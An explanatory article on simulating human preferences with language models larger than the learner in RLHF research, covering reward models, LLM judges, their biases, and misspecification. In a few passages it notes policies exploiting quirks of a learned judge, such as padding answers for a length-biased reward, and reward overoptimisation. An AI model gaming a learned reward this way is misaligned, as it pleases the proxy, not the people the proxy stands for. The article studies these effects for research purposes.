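# Simulating human preferences with a model larger than the learner, and checking whether the simulation is realistic

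## What a simulated human is and what it is used for

Developers of language models routinely show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind of answer people pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect from people, so researchers often use a program instead. The program receives the question and the two answers and returns a choice, as a person would. Such a program is called a simulated human, or simulator.

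Most recent simulators are language models, often much larger than the model being trained. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained models with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on choices from a simulator based on the far larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They argue that real people's choices may also be more complex than a language model's behaviour, so results obtained with a simulator more complex than the model being trained are more likely to carry over to people. How much this argument matters depends on what the simulator is used for.

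### From choices to scores

Preference learning starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes two responses, and a person picks one. A single choice carries very little information, so the developer collects many. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and had them rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for the sort of response the contractors favoured. Finally, they adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, so that its responses scored higher. The contractors preferred responses from a policy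 trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model scores the policy's responses in place of people because training requires scores for far more responses than anyone could read. It also determines whose preferences the policy learns. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly. Any simulator fitted to such data likewise represents the people who labelled it.

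To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which is a close relative of chess ratings. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A reward of 5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

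A simulator that already has scores for two responses can use the formula to compute the probability of each choice, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Reward model training uses the formula in reverse, starting with the observed choices and searching for scores that make them probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

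The formula assumes that the chance of someone choosing the lower-scoring option shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real people misread things and press the wrong button even on easy questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adjusts for this by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time.

### Drawing many responses and keeping the best

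A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. Each answer therefore takes N times the computation. The method is useful for experiments because increasing N makes the selection depend more strongly on the reward model's scores.

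*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best of N responses from a policy beats an ordinary response from the same policy at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. Each of the N+1 responses has the same chance of being the best, so the ordinary one wins with probability 1/(N+1). Ties can only lower the selected response's win rate. This win rate is measured with the reward function that selected the response. It may be a good deal lower if people judge the same pairs, since they may not prefer the response that the reward model scored highest.

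Papers also report how far the selection has moved the policy from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Beirami and colleagues showed that log N − (N−1)/N is only an upper bound on this divergence. Many papers treat it as the exact value, but plotting results against it may overstate the distance.

### The first stand-ins

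The early simulated humans were very simple because the tasks came with a score. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which showed better behaviour, and the system had to learn the goal from those answers alone. For comparison, the researchers replaced the contractor with a "synthetic oracle", which picked whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. The reward was hidden from the system, but the researchers could use it to measure exactly how well the system had learned.

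"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also compared human feedback with synthetic feedback, which makes it an early check on a simulator. On eight robotics tasks, it compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones, and found that human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient. On most of seven Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the performance of a synthetic set 40% smaller.

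So the oracle was somewhat flattering, as one would expect of a judge that never slips. But the exceptions went both ways. People did better than the oracle at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the game Qbert the system failed to beat the first level on human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. (Each human result comes from a single run, so no one task should carry much weight.)

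The oracle was more useful for finding out which parts of the algorithm mattered. The researchers removed the parts one at a time and retrained the system several times for each variant, using only synthetic labels. They found that collecting every comparison at the start of training can go badly wrong. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies.

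Ordinary text has no built-in score, so *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a mock reward for sentiment in some of its experiments. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) fitted a reward model built on Gemini Pro to Anthropic's datasets of human preferences, then used it to answer queries from learners built on the much smaller Gemini Nano. Other researchers skip the fitting and prompt a general-purpose language model to choose the better of two responses.

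The Atari score was the goal of the game, whatever anyone thought of it, whereas a learned reward model is an estimate of what some people wanted. Its scores count as the truth in an experiment only because the experimenter chooses to treat them that way.

### Comparing training methods

The oldest reason to simulate people is to find out which training method works best before paying for human labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) state in *AlpacaFarm* that their goal is to analyse methods and carry the insights over to training with human labels, not to train a good model on simulated data. Simulation can save a great many labels. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms with a pool of 200,000 training prompts and developed each by trial and error. With people, every failed attempt would have required another batch of labels. They report that the best of the four needed fewer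 than 20,000 choices to match what the conventional approach, which gathers all its labels before training, reached with 200,000.

A simulated human used to compare methods can have unusual preferences. It could prefer text with more semicolons, for example, provided that this preference were as hard to learn from its choices as human preferences are from ours. The methods must rank in the same order as they would with real humans, and for a claim like "ten times fewer labels", the size of the gaps between them must carry over too. Whether this happens depends much more on how complicated the simulator's preferences are and how often its choices contradict each other than on whether it has good judgement.

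The ranking of learning methods can change with the simulator. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) first tested its methods against a reward model that always picked the response with the higher score, and then against GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, prompted to act as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, learning curves were more erratic, and two existing methods for choosing informative comparisons, APL and XPO, reversed their earlier results. APL learned quickly but then fell behind plain online learning (training on fresh responses without any special choice of comparisons), while XPO finished ahead of it. The paper's own method still performed best. The two simulators' results for APL and XPO cannot both match what would happen with human judges, and an experimenter who used only one simulator would not have seen the disagreement.

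### Producing labels for a model that people will use

A developer can also keep the simulator's labels and ship the model trained on them. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it first appeared in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote about ten principles in plain language, and a language model then chose the better of two responses to a harmful prompt according to a principle. They mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, fitted one reward model to the mixture, and trained the policy against it. Interconnects' *Beyond human data* explains that RLAIF is the general method and Constitutional AI is a particular way of using it to make a model less harmful.

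The labeller in that experiment is only loosely a simulated human, because Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid behaviour that their human labellers had taught earlier models. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. A faithful simulation of those crowdworkers would have reproduced this fault. The test for a labeller of this kind is therefore whether people are happy with the resulting model, and agreement with the old labels is at best weak evidence of that.

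Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared policies trained on AI labels with policies trained on human labels. A large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, labelled the data for policies built on the smallest version, and human evaluators judged the results. On summarisation, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the same model before preference training 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmlessness, the policy trained on AI labels did better, with 88% of its responses rated harmless against 76% for the policy trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

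A more surprising result came when the smallest model also did the labelling. On summarisation its choices matched human ones only 62.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, yet evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. A plausible explanation is that many of the errors were random and largely cancelled out over thousands of labels. If the errors are consistent, however, the policy learns them as if they were preferences, and Lee and colleagues warn that training may then amplify the labeller's biases. The comparison of methods has nearly the opposite requirement, because human-like inconsistency, which is of no use in training labels, is part of what makes the simulation realistic.

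Developers have since moved further from imitating people. Lambert describes training on rubrics, in which a language model writes a checklist for each prompt and a response is rewarded for meeting the criteria. In one of his examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the first item on the checklist is that the response contains exactly five.

### Grading finished systems

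Simulated humans are also used to evaluate models. An early case was Vicuna, an open chatbot whose core claim to quality, as Interconnects notes, rested on ratings from GPT-4. The usual measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one system's response to a baseline's. Asghari and colleagues compute theirs over 1,000 prompts kept out of training. During training, their simulator chooses between two responses at random, weighted by the preference probability, and returns only the choice, as a person would. For evaluation, it returns the probability itself, which avoids adding random noise to the win rate.

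An examiner has to rank systems as people would, even when the systems differ a lot in style. Errors that correlate with style are therefore the most dangerous. Length is often suspected of causing such errors. Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer responses than the starting model. They were concerned that this might sway even human evaluators, so they corrected for length and found that the policies kept their advantage.

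A model should also not be evaluated by the same simulator that trained it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of human labellers who trained it, since a good result shows that the model fitted those labellers but leaves open whether their judgements capture what people care about. Asghari and colleagues use one simulator for both training and evaluation. This is a sensible design for ranking algorithms by how fast they learn a given set of preferences. But the win rate is much weaker evidence that people would like the resulting model better, because any quirk of the simulator that the policy has learned to exploit raises its win rate.

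## Building the simulated judge from a larger model

One way to build a simulated judge is to take a language model larger than the learner's and train it as a reward model on human comparisons. Two Google DeepMind teams have done this, one in 2024 and one in 2026. The first team disclosed much more about its simulator than the second did.

### The Gemini Pro simulator

Dwaracherla and colleagues built the simulated judge in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* from the body of Gemini Pro, which they call the torso. The torso reads a prompt and a response and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They added a linear head, which computes a score by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results. The torso started with the weights Gemini Pro had learned in pretraining by predicting the next word, so it could already represent what a text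 was about. The head started with random weights, so its first scores were arbitrary.

The researchers then trained both parts together on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, in which crowdworkers had picked the better of two replies from an AI assistant. Training minimised cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm penalty that ordinary reward models use. It also changed the torso's weights, so the network could learn to represent features that matter to a judge, such as whether a reply dodges the question, even if those features had been little use for predicting the next word.

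On comparisons kept out of training, the network gave the higher score to the response that the person chose 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. Both accuracies are higher than those of the largest models in the 2022 Anthropic paper that introduced the datasets. The simulator uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn scores into choices. For one pair of responses, whose scores differed by only 0.30, it chose the first 57.5% of the time.

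The learner's reward model is far smaller. It takes embeddings from Gemini Nano, whose weights stay fixed, and passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units each to get a score. If an embedding contains a few thousand numbers, this network has well under a million adjustable parameters. Some learners use ten such networks and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty.

The two reward models differ in more than size. The simulator's training could adapt a whole language model to human preferences, whereas the learner can use only the information in Nano's embeddings. If two responses differ in a way that those embeddings barely reflect, no number of simulated choices will teach the learner to tell them apart. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and expect that tuning Nano as well would improve performance. Their design doesn't separate the effect of the difference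 in size from the effect of freezing Nano.

### The Gemini 1.5 Pro simulator

Asghari and colleagues took the same general approach, fitting a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to human feedback, but their learners are much stronger. The policy and its reward model start from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, another family of Google models, and training adjusts the reward model's whole network, not only its head. This removes most of the difficulty in telling the effects of a small model from those of a frozen one.

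The researchers do not say how many human comparisons the simulator was built from, who made them, or how accurately it predicts held-out choices. They describe Gemini 1.5 Pro only as "much larger" than the Gemma models. The prompts come from an internal repository, and the researchers say they do not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

The missing accuracy figure is the most serious of these gaps. Google's private feedback may well be better and more plentiful than Anthropic's 2022 data, so the newer simulator could easily be more accurate, but nobody outside Google can check. Another group could at least fit an open model to the same Anthropic comparisons used for the 2024 simulator and see whether the results replicate.

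Both experiments also use a simulator and a learner from the same company. If the two models were trained on similar text, the simulator's preferences may be easier for the learner to learn than a person's, regardless of how much the models differ in size.

### Fitting a judge or prompting one

Researchers who lack a large set of human comparisons usually prompt a general-purpose language model instead. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt written for the chat test MT-Bench. The model is instructed to act as an impartial judge of two answers, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It is also instructed to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.

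A judge of this kind can give a probability for each verdict as well as a single letter. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a researcher can read this probability from the model's output probabilities, or estimate it by asking many times and counting the votes. The simulator can then sample from these probabilities, though nothing guarantees that they match the share of people who would pick each answer.

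Prompting costs almost nothing to set up and more to run. Judges often do better if they write out their reasoning, and careful researchers put each pair to the judge twice, with the answers swapped. In tests by Mahan and colleagues, a prompted Llama model with eight billion parameters matched the labels in a dataset called UltraFeedback 52% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, and both figures already rest on a majority vote over 32 attempts. Reward models fitted to the same kind of labels reached about 73 or 74%, and a standard one reads each response once and returns a number. (UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model, so these results show how well one machine can copy another.)

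Three recent studies made the comparison with human choices:

- Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used pairs of short stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred.
- Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, used votes from people who had tried out two AI-built websites.
- Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked annotators to compare two positions for an advertisement inside a chatbot's answer. Annotators could declare a tie, so random guessing would score 33%.

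| Study | Human choices for fitting | Best prompted judge | Best fitted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, stories | 43,827 | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78% (Llama, 8 billion parameters) |
| Chi and colleagues, websites | 20,160 | 69.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70.2% or 70.8%, as the paper gives both (Qwen, 9 billion) |
| Ai and colleagues, ads marked as sponsored | part of 18,576 | 48.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.5% (Qwen, 8 billion) |
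| Ai and colleagues, unmarked ads | part of 18,576 | 50.3% (GPT-5.4) | 55.8% (Qwen, 8 billion) |

Small fitted models beat prompted ones each time. On websites, the margin was less than two points, and Chi and colleagues had picked their two prompted judges partly because they were cheap, so a stronger judge might have closed the gap. The advertising study gives the clearest evidence that training on human choices is why the fitted models did better. Before that training, the Qwen model scored 40.3% and 36.5%, below all eight of the leading models that Ai and colleagues prompted. Afterwards, it beat each of the eight and their majority vote.

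This advantage depends on the fitted judge having learned from choices like the ones it has to predict. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing reward models on subjective preferences about writing, and those that output a single score averaged 52.7%, barely better than chance. Reward models can also differ widely in accuracy. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary one predicted 73.9% of human votes on 195 pairs of coding answers, while a public one predicted 57.3% on the same pairs. The 2024 DeepMind simulator learned from replies by Anthropic's models but then had to judge replies by Gemini Nano, so its 75.5% may not hold for those replies.

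### Biases and repeatability

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the order of two responses cannot change its preference. A prompted judge reads both at once, and their order often affects its verdict. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order, their eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and even the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. Researchers can fairly easily stop this bias from favouring either response by randomising the order or averaging over both orders.

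A consistent difference between the judge's preferences and people's is harder to remove. People in the advertising study preferred an ad at the end of the answer if it was labelled "sponsored", and late within the answer if it was not. Seven of the eight judges favoured the end in both cases. On a scale that divides a total of 1 among four positions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 0.85 for labelled ads, compared with 0.36 for people. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that if the judge's departures from human preferences correlate with features that the learner's reward model uses, they can bias the fitted rewards away from what people want, and collecting more labels from the same judge will not remove that bias.

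*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared verdicts from prompted judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The judges' raw verdicts could rank models differently from the human votes, but a small set of human-labelled comparisons was enough to estimate and correct the bias in each win rate. This method corrects the final score of a finished model, but not the individual labels that a learner has already trained on.

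Fitted judges also pick up biases from their data. In the Reddit data, the preferred story in each pair was longer 65% of the time until Fein and colleagues removed pairs to balance the lengths. When they fitted a small reward model to 1.03 million pairs without this balancing, it strongly preferred longer stories and levelled off at 70% accuracy on the balanced test. The much smaller balanced set gave better results. Human data therefore needs careful preparation before it can produce a good judge, and the amount of data is a poor guide to how good the judge will be.

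A fitted reward model is easy to keep constant, because anyone who has the weights can give it the same text next year and get the same score, apart from small numerical differences. Refitting it can change the results. In tests by Chi and colleagues, accuracy varied by around half a percentage point between runs with different random seeds. A prompted judge stays constant only if the model, the prompt and the sampling settings all do. The prompt's wording can matter enough that Fein and colleagues wrote five prompts and kept the one that did best on a validation sample.

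Many prompted judges run on a company's servers, and the company may update the model under the same name or withdraw it. If the model changes halfway through a study, learners trained before and after the change have in effect been judged by different people, so a difference in their win rates may come from the change in judge. Once the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

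The researcher also can't assume that another good model can replace the judge. The eight judges in the advertising study agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sensible precautions are to request a dated version of the model, save every query and verdict, and periodically retest the judge on a fixed set of pairs to see whether its answers have changed. Using a model with downloadable weights avoids the problem.

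### What 75% accuracy means

A score of 75% is better for predicting human preferences than for a test with right answers, where it would be mediocre. Each comparison in a preference dataset typically records one person's choice, and someone else might have chosen differently. If 70% of people would pick response A, a judge that estimated this figure exactly would predict A and still be wrong about three people in ten.

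The best possible accuracy depends on how often people agree. If a share p of people prefer A, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)², while the best prediction is right with probability p or 1−p, whichever is larger. Now suppose that, averaged over a whole dataset, two people agree at rate a. The highest accuracy that any judge could reach then lies somewhere between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

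A perfect judge's accuracy equals a, the rate at which two people agree, if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. It reaches the upper value if every pair divides people in the same proportion. If two people agree 80% of the time, a perfect judge would score between 80% and 89%, so a simulator at 75.5% would have room to improve. If they agree 63% of the time, no judge could score above about 75.5%, and the simulator would already be as accurate as possible. Dwaracherla and colleagues do not report how often two people agreed on these comparisons, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

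People's preferences can be consistent overall even when the ceiling on predicting individual verdicts is low. In the advertising study, the best judges predicted only about half of the individual verdicts. But when Ai and colleagues randomly split the human data in half and estimated the most popular ad positions from each half, the estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

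A larger model may add little accuracy. On websites that were games, Chi and colleagues found that reward models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each agreed with people 70.2% of the time, while one with 27 billion agreed 71.4% of the time. Disagreement among the voters may have limited the accuracy of all three, or 8,640 training comparisons may have been too few for the largest model to benefit from its size.

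The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which determines how the simulator behaves. If someone multiplied all the simulator's scores by ten, its accuracy would remain 75.5%, but on the pair where it favoured one response 57.5% of the time, it would now favour that response 95% of the time. The learner would receive much less noisy labels. Cross-entropy training does discourage exaggerated scores, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. But to confirm that the scale is right, a researcher would have to check the probabilities themselves, for instance by seeing whether people choose the favoured response about 60% of the time when the simulator's probability is 60%.

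Judges with the same accuracy can have very different preferences. If two judges are each right 75% of the time but make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on half of all comparisons. One judge might err at random, and another whenever the worse answer is longer. A policy trained against the second would learn to pad its answers.

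## Choosing how much larger the simulator should be

Many researchers make the simulated judge much larger than the learner and justify the choice in a sentence or two. Their justification depends on the assumption that people's preferences are more complicated than anything the learner can represent.

### The reason researchers give

According to *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the Gemini Pro simulator is larger than the Gemini Nano learner to reflect the possibility that people behave in more complex ways than the learner's model allows. This claims only that the simulator resembles people in that respect. Asghari and colleagues go further and predict that their results will carry over better to people, which an experiment with human labels could test.

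Groups with smaller models make similar arguments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeat the cycle of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training the policy. Their simulator was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The learner's reward models had 70 million or 160 million, so the simulator was about 100 or 44 times larger. They write that this difference justifies using the simulator in place of human labellers.

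*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents the size gap as an analogy. A company that trains a chatbot uses a large reward model to imitate an even larger "human reward model". A researcher can reproduce the problem on a smaller scale by using a small reward model to imitate a large one. The analogy assumes that a person is like a very large model, and that relative size matters more than any difference in kind between models and people.

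### Error that more labels cannot remove

If the simulator and the learner's reward model are networks of the same design and size, some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the simulator's scores exactly. With enough labels, training can come close to finding that setting, at least for the kinds of response that appear in the comparisons. Until then, any mistakes the learner makes come from having too little data.

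A learner trained on real people's preferences may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches what people want. Some error will then remain however many labels the researcher buys. An experiment in which the learner can match the simulator exactly leaves this error out, so it can make collecting more labels look more worthwhile than it is.

A toy example shows how large the remaining error can be. Suppose that each response has two features, x1 and x2, which vary independently and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). People's true reward is

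r = x1 + 0.75·x2

The learner can detect x1, such as how clearly a response is written, but not x2, such as how accurate its facts are. The best it can do is rank responses by x1.

The variance of r is 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625, so its standard deviation is 1.25. The correlation between x1 and r is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8. If two normally distributed quantities have correlation ρ, the probability that they put a random pair of responses in the same order is

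1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With ρ = 0.8, this comes to 0.5 + 0.927/3.142, or about 79.5%. The learner gets about one pair in five wrong even if it trains on a billion error-free labels. A learner that could detect both features would eventually get every pair right.

Noisy labels make this problem harder to notice. If people chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a learner that knew r exactly would predict about 76% of their choices, and the learner that detects only x1 would predict about 70%. The difference between them would shrink from 20 points to 6. A researcher who saw only the 70% figure might attribute all the errors to noise.

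The missing feature also limits how much the learner can improve the responses. In best-of-N selection, for any N, choosing the response with the highest x1 achieves on average 80% of the gain in true reward that comes from choosing the one with the highest r. With 100 candidates, the number that *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* used, the average gain is about 2.5 instead of 3.1.

### How misspecification can change which method wins

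Most experiments with simulated humans compare training methods, so the size gap matters most if it can change which method performs best. Ackermann and colleagues analyse a case in which it could. A developer fits the reward model to comparisons between responses from the starting policy, then trains the policy, which gradually changes its responses. A misspecified reward model can't be right about everything, and the approximation that best fits the original responses won't be the best one for the new responses.

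In the toy example, suppose the trained policy's clearest responses tend to have the worst facts, so x1 and x2 now have a correlation of −0.8. On average, an extra point of x1 used to come with one extra point of true reward. It now comes with 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4 points, but the old reward model still gives it a full point. More comparisons between the original responses would not correct this error.

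Ackermann and colleagues address this by reweighting the comparisons the developer already has. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response in a pair, and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times as much when the developer next fits the reward model. In their tests on summarisation and chatbot responses, this worked significantly better than standard RLHF.

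The advantage of the weighting depends on misspecification, meaning that the reward model cannot match the simulator exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for old and new responses, and with plentiful labels the weighting would not help. A researcher who tested the method with a simulator the learner could match might wrongly conclude that the method was useless.

Asghari and colleagues compared online algorithms, which keep updating the reward model on responses from the current policy, with an offline baseline that uses only responses from the original policy. If the reward model is misspecified, the online algorithms have an advantage that might remain however many offline labels are added. Part of the measured gain may therefore depend on how badly the learner's reward model fits the simulator, and that part could be larger or smaller with people.

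Misspecification can also mislead algorithms that choose comparisons on which several networks disagree. If none of the networks can detect x2, they can all agree and still be wrong about a fifth of pairs. An experiment without misspecification would not reveal this weakness.

### A small learner in a big world

The size gap between simulator and learner resembles the "big world hypothesis" from continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning for as long as they run. Khurram Javed presented the hypothesis in a talk in March 2023 and published it with Richard Sutton in 2024. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy.

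Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turned this idea into a definition. An agent receives a stream of observations and predicts what will come next. Its capacity, c, is a limit on how much information about past observations it can retain. Its error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities given the full history. If L(c) is the lowest error that any agent with capacity c can achieve, an environment is k-complex when

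L(c) = Θ(1/c^k)

for some positive k. The symbol Θ means that, for large c, the error stays between two constant multiples of 1/c^k. If k is 1, ten times the capacity reduces the error to about a tenth. If k is 0.5, it reduces the error to about a third. The agent keeps benefiting from more capacity at the same rate, however large it already is. Kumar and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks lack this property, because sufficiently large agents gain less and less from growing further.

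Their paper is about continual learning, so applying the definition to preference simulators is an interpretation. It seems natural, since Benjamin Van Roy is an author of that paper and of both DeepMind papers.

On this interpretation, a simulator is large enough if bigger learners keep getting closer to its preferences at a steady rate. A researcher could test this by training learners of several sizes on plentiful simulated labels and plotting the remaining error against learner size on log-log axes. A straight downward line would suggest that the simulator still resembles a big world. If the error instead drops sharply towards zero, the learners have become large enough to reproduce the simulator's preferences.

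A large enough learner must eventually be able to catch up with the simulator, because a learner with the same architecture could copy it exactly. A simulator of fixed size is therefore not k-complex in the strict sense, and can only look like a big world to learners that are much smaller.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that explicit limits on an agent can be ad hoc. They point out that capacity in Kumar and colleagues' sense is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that limiting the agent restricts what researchers can learn from making it larger. They propose making the agent part of the environment instead, so that the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

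Parameters are easy to count, but nobody knows what ratio of simulator parameters to learner parameters would represent a person. Wolf and colleagues' ratio of 100 is no easier to justify than 10 or 1,000.

The big world hypothesis also gives a reason to distrust the simulator. In a podcast described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". If human preferences are part of this big world, even a very large reward model leaves much of them out, and a learner trained on its choices cannot discover what is missing.

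### Why a larger model need not be more like a person

The number of parameters in a simulator limits how complicated its preferences can be, but its preferences on the questions in the experiment may be much simpler than this limit allows. For example, a reward model with a hundred billion parameters might nearly always prefer the longer response, and a tiny learner could copy that preference from a few hundred labels.

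Conversely, very simple programs can be hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues illustrate a big world with Rule 110, a program that updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so the rule fits in a table with eight entries. The researchers hid part of the row from neural networks and had them predict the rest. The networks' error fell with depth roughly as k-complexity requires.

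Rule 110 is unrelated to human preferences, so a simulator based on it could be far too complex for the learner and an experimenter could still learn nothing from it about training with people. In the toy example, the learner orders 79.5% of pairs correctly whether x2 is factual accuracy or the number of commas. But if training makes responses clearer and less accurate without changing the number of commas, the results in the two cases will soon differ. The simulator therefore needs to be complex in the same ways as people, which is a much stronger requirement than being hard for the learner to copy.

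A researcher can measure the misfit between simulator and learner more directly by training the learner on noiseless labels than by comparing parameter counts. Any number of these labels can be generated by choosing the response that the simulator scores higher. If the learner's accuracy on new pairs levels off at 95% as labels are added, the remaining 5% is roughly the error that more labels of this kind will not remove. Some of that error may come from failures of training rather than limits of the network, but either would affect the experiment.

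A simulator related to the learner may be biased towards it, and the learner may find it unusually easy to learn from. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators preferred responses from the model they were built on. They controlled for this bias by using the same training data for all the methods they compared. When a Gemini model judges responses from a related model, the researcher should at least check for a similar preference.

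Choosing models from unrelated families may help, but perhaps only partly. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, models from different companies may represent responses in similar ways, which would make the simulator's preferences unusually easy for the learner to learn, even if the simulator were much larger.

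Dubois and colleagues also found that a powerful simulator can lead to the wrong conclusion. When they used GPT-4 with a single prompt to judge responses from models based on LLaMA 7B, best-of-1024 selection looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results from human labels were very different. Another simulator, whose answers varied more like those of human annotators, did not produce this error. The single GPT-4 judge was already far more capable than the learner, so there was little reason to expect a larger judge to fix the problem.

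### A wrong model of how people choose

Increasing the size of the simulator's reward model doesn't introduce misspecification in how scores become choices. In both DeepMind experiments, the simulator and the learner's reward model use the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner's assumption about this step is correct even if it can't represent the scores.

People may not choose as if each response had a single score. Someone might prefer a short answer to a medium one, and a medium answer to a long one, because each step saves time and loses little detail. But when comparing the short answer with the long one, the same person might notice how much is missing and prefer the long one. No set of scores fits all three choices, so a simulator that gives each response a single score cannot consistently reproduce them, however large it is.

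The effects of a wrong model of human behaviour depend on how the model is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies systems that infer a reward from demonstrations, which are records of what people did, instead of from choices between pairs. Such a system assumes a model of how people act when they have a given goal, and looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

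Their first theorem shows that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering a vehicle, tiny errors in this model can lead to a badly wrong reward. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a pattern of true behaviour arbitrarily close to the model that produces such an error. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two settings of those parameters. The result does not depend on an unlucky sample, because the true behaviour also makes every recorded action the most probable one.

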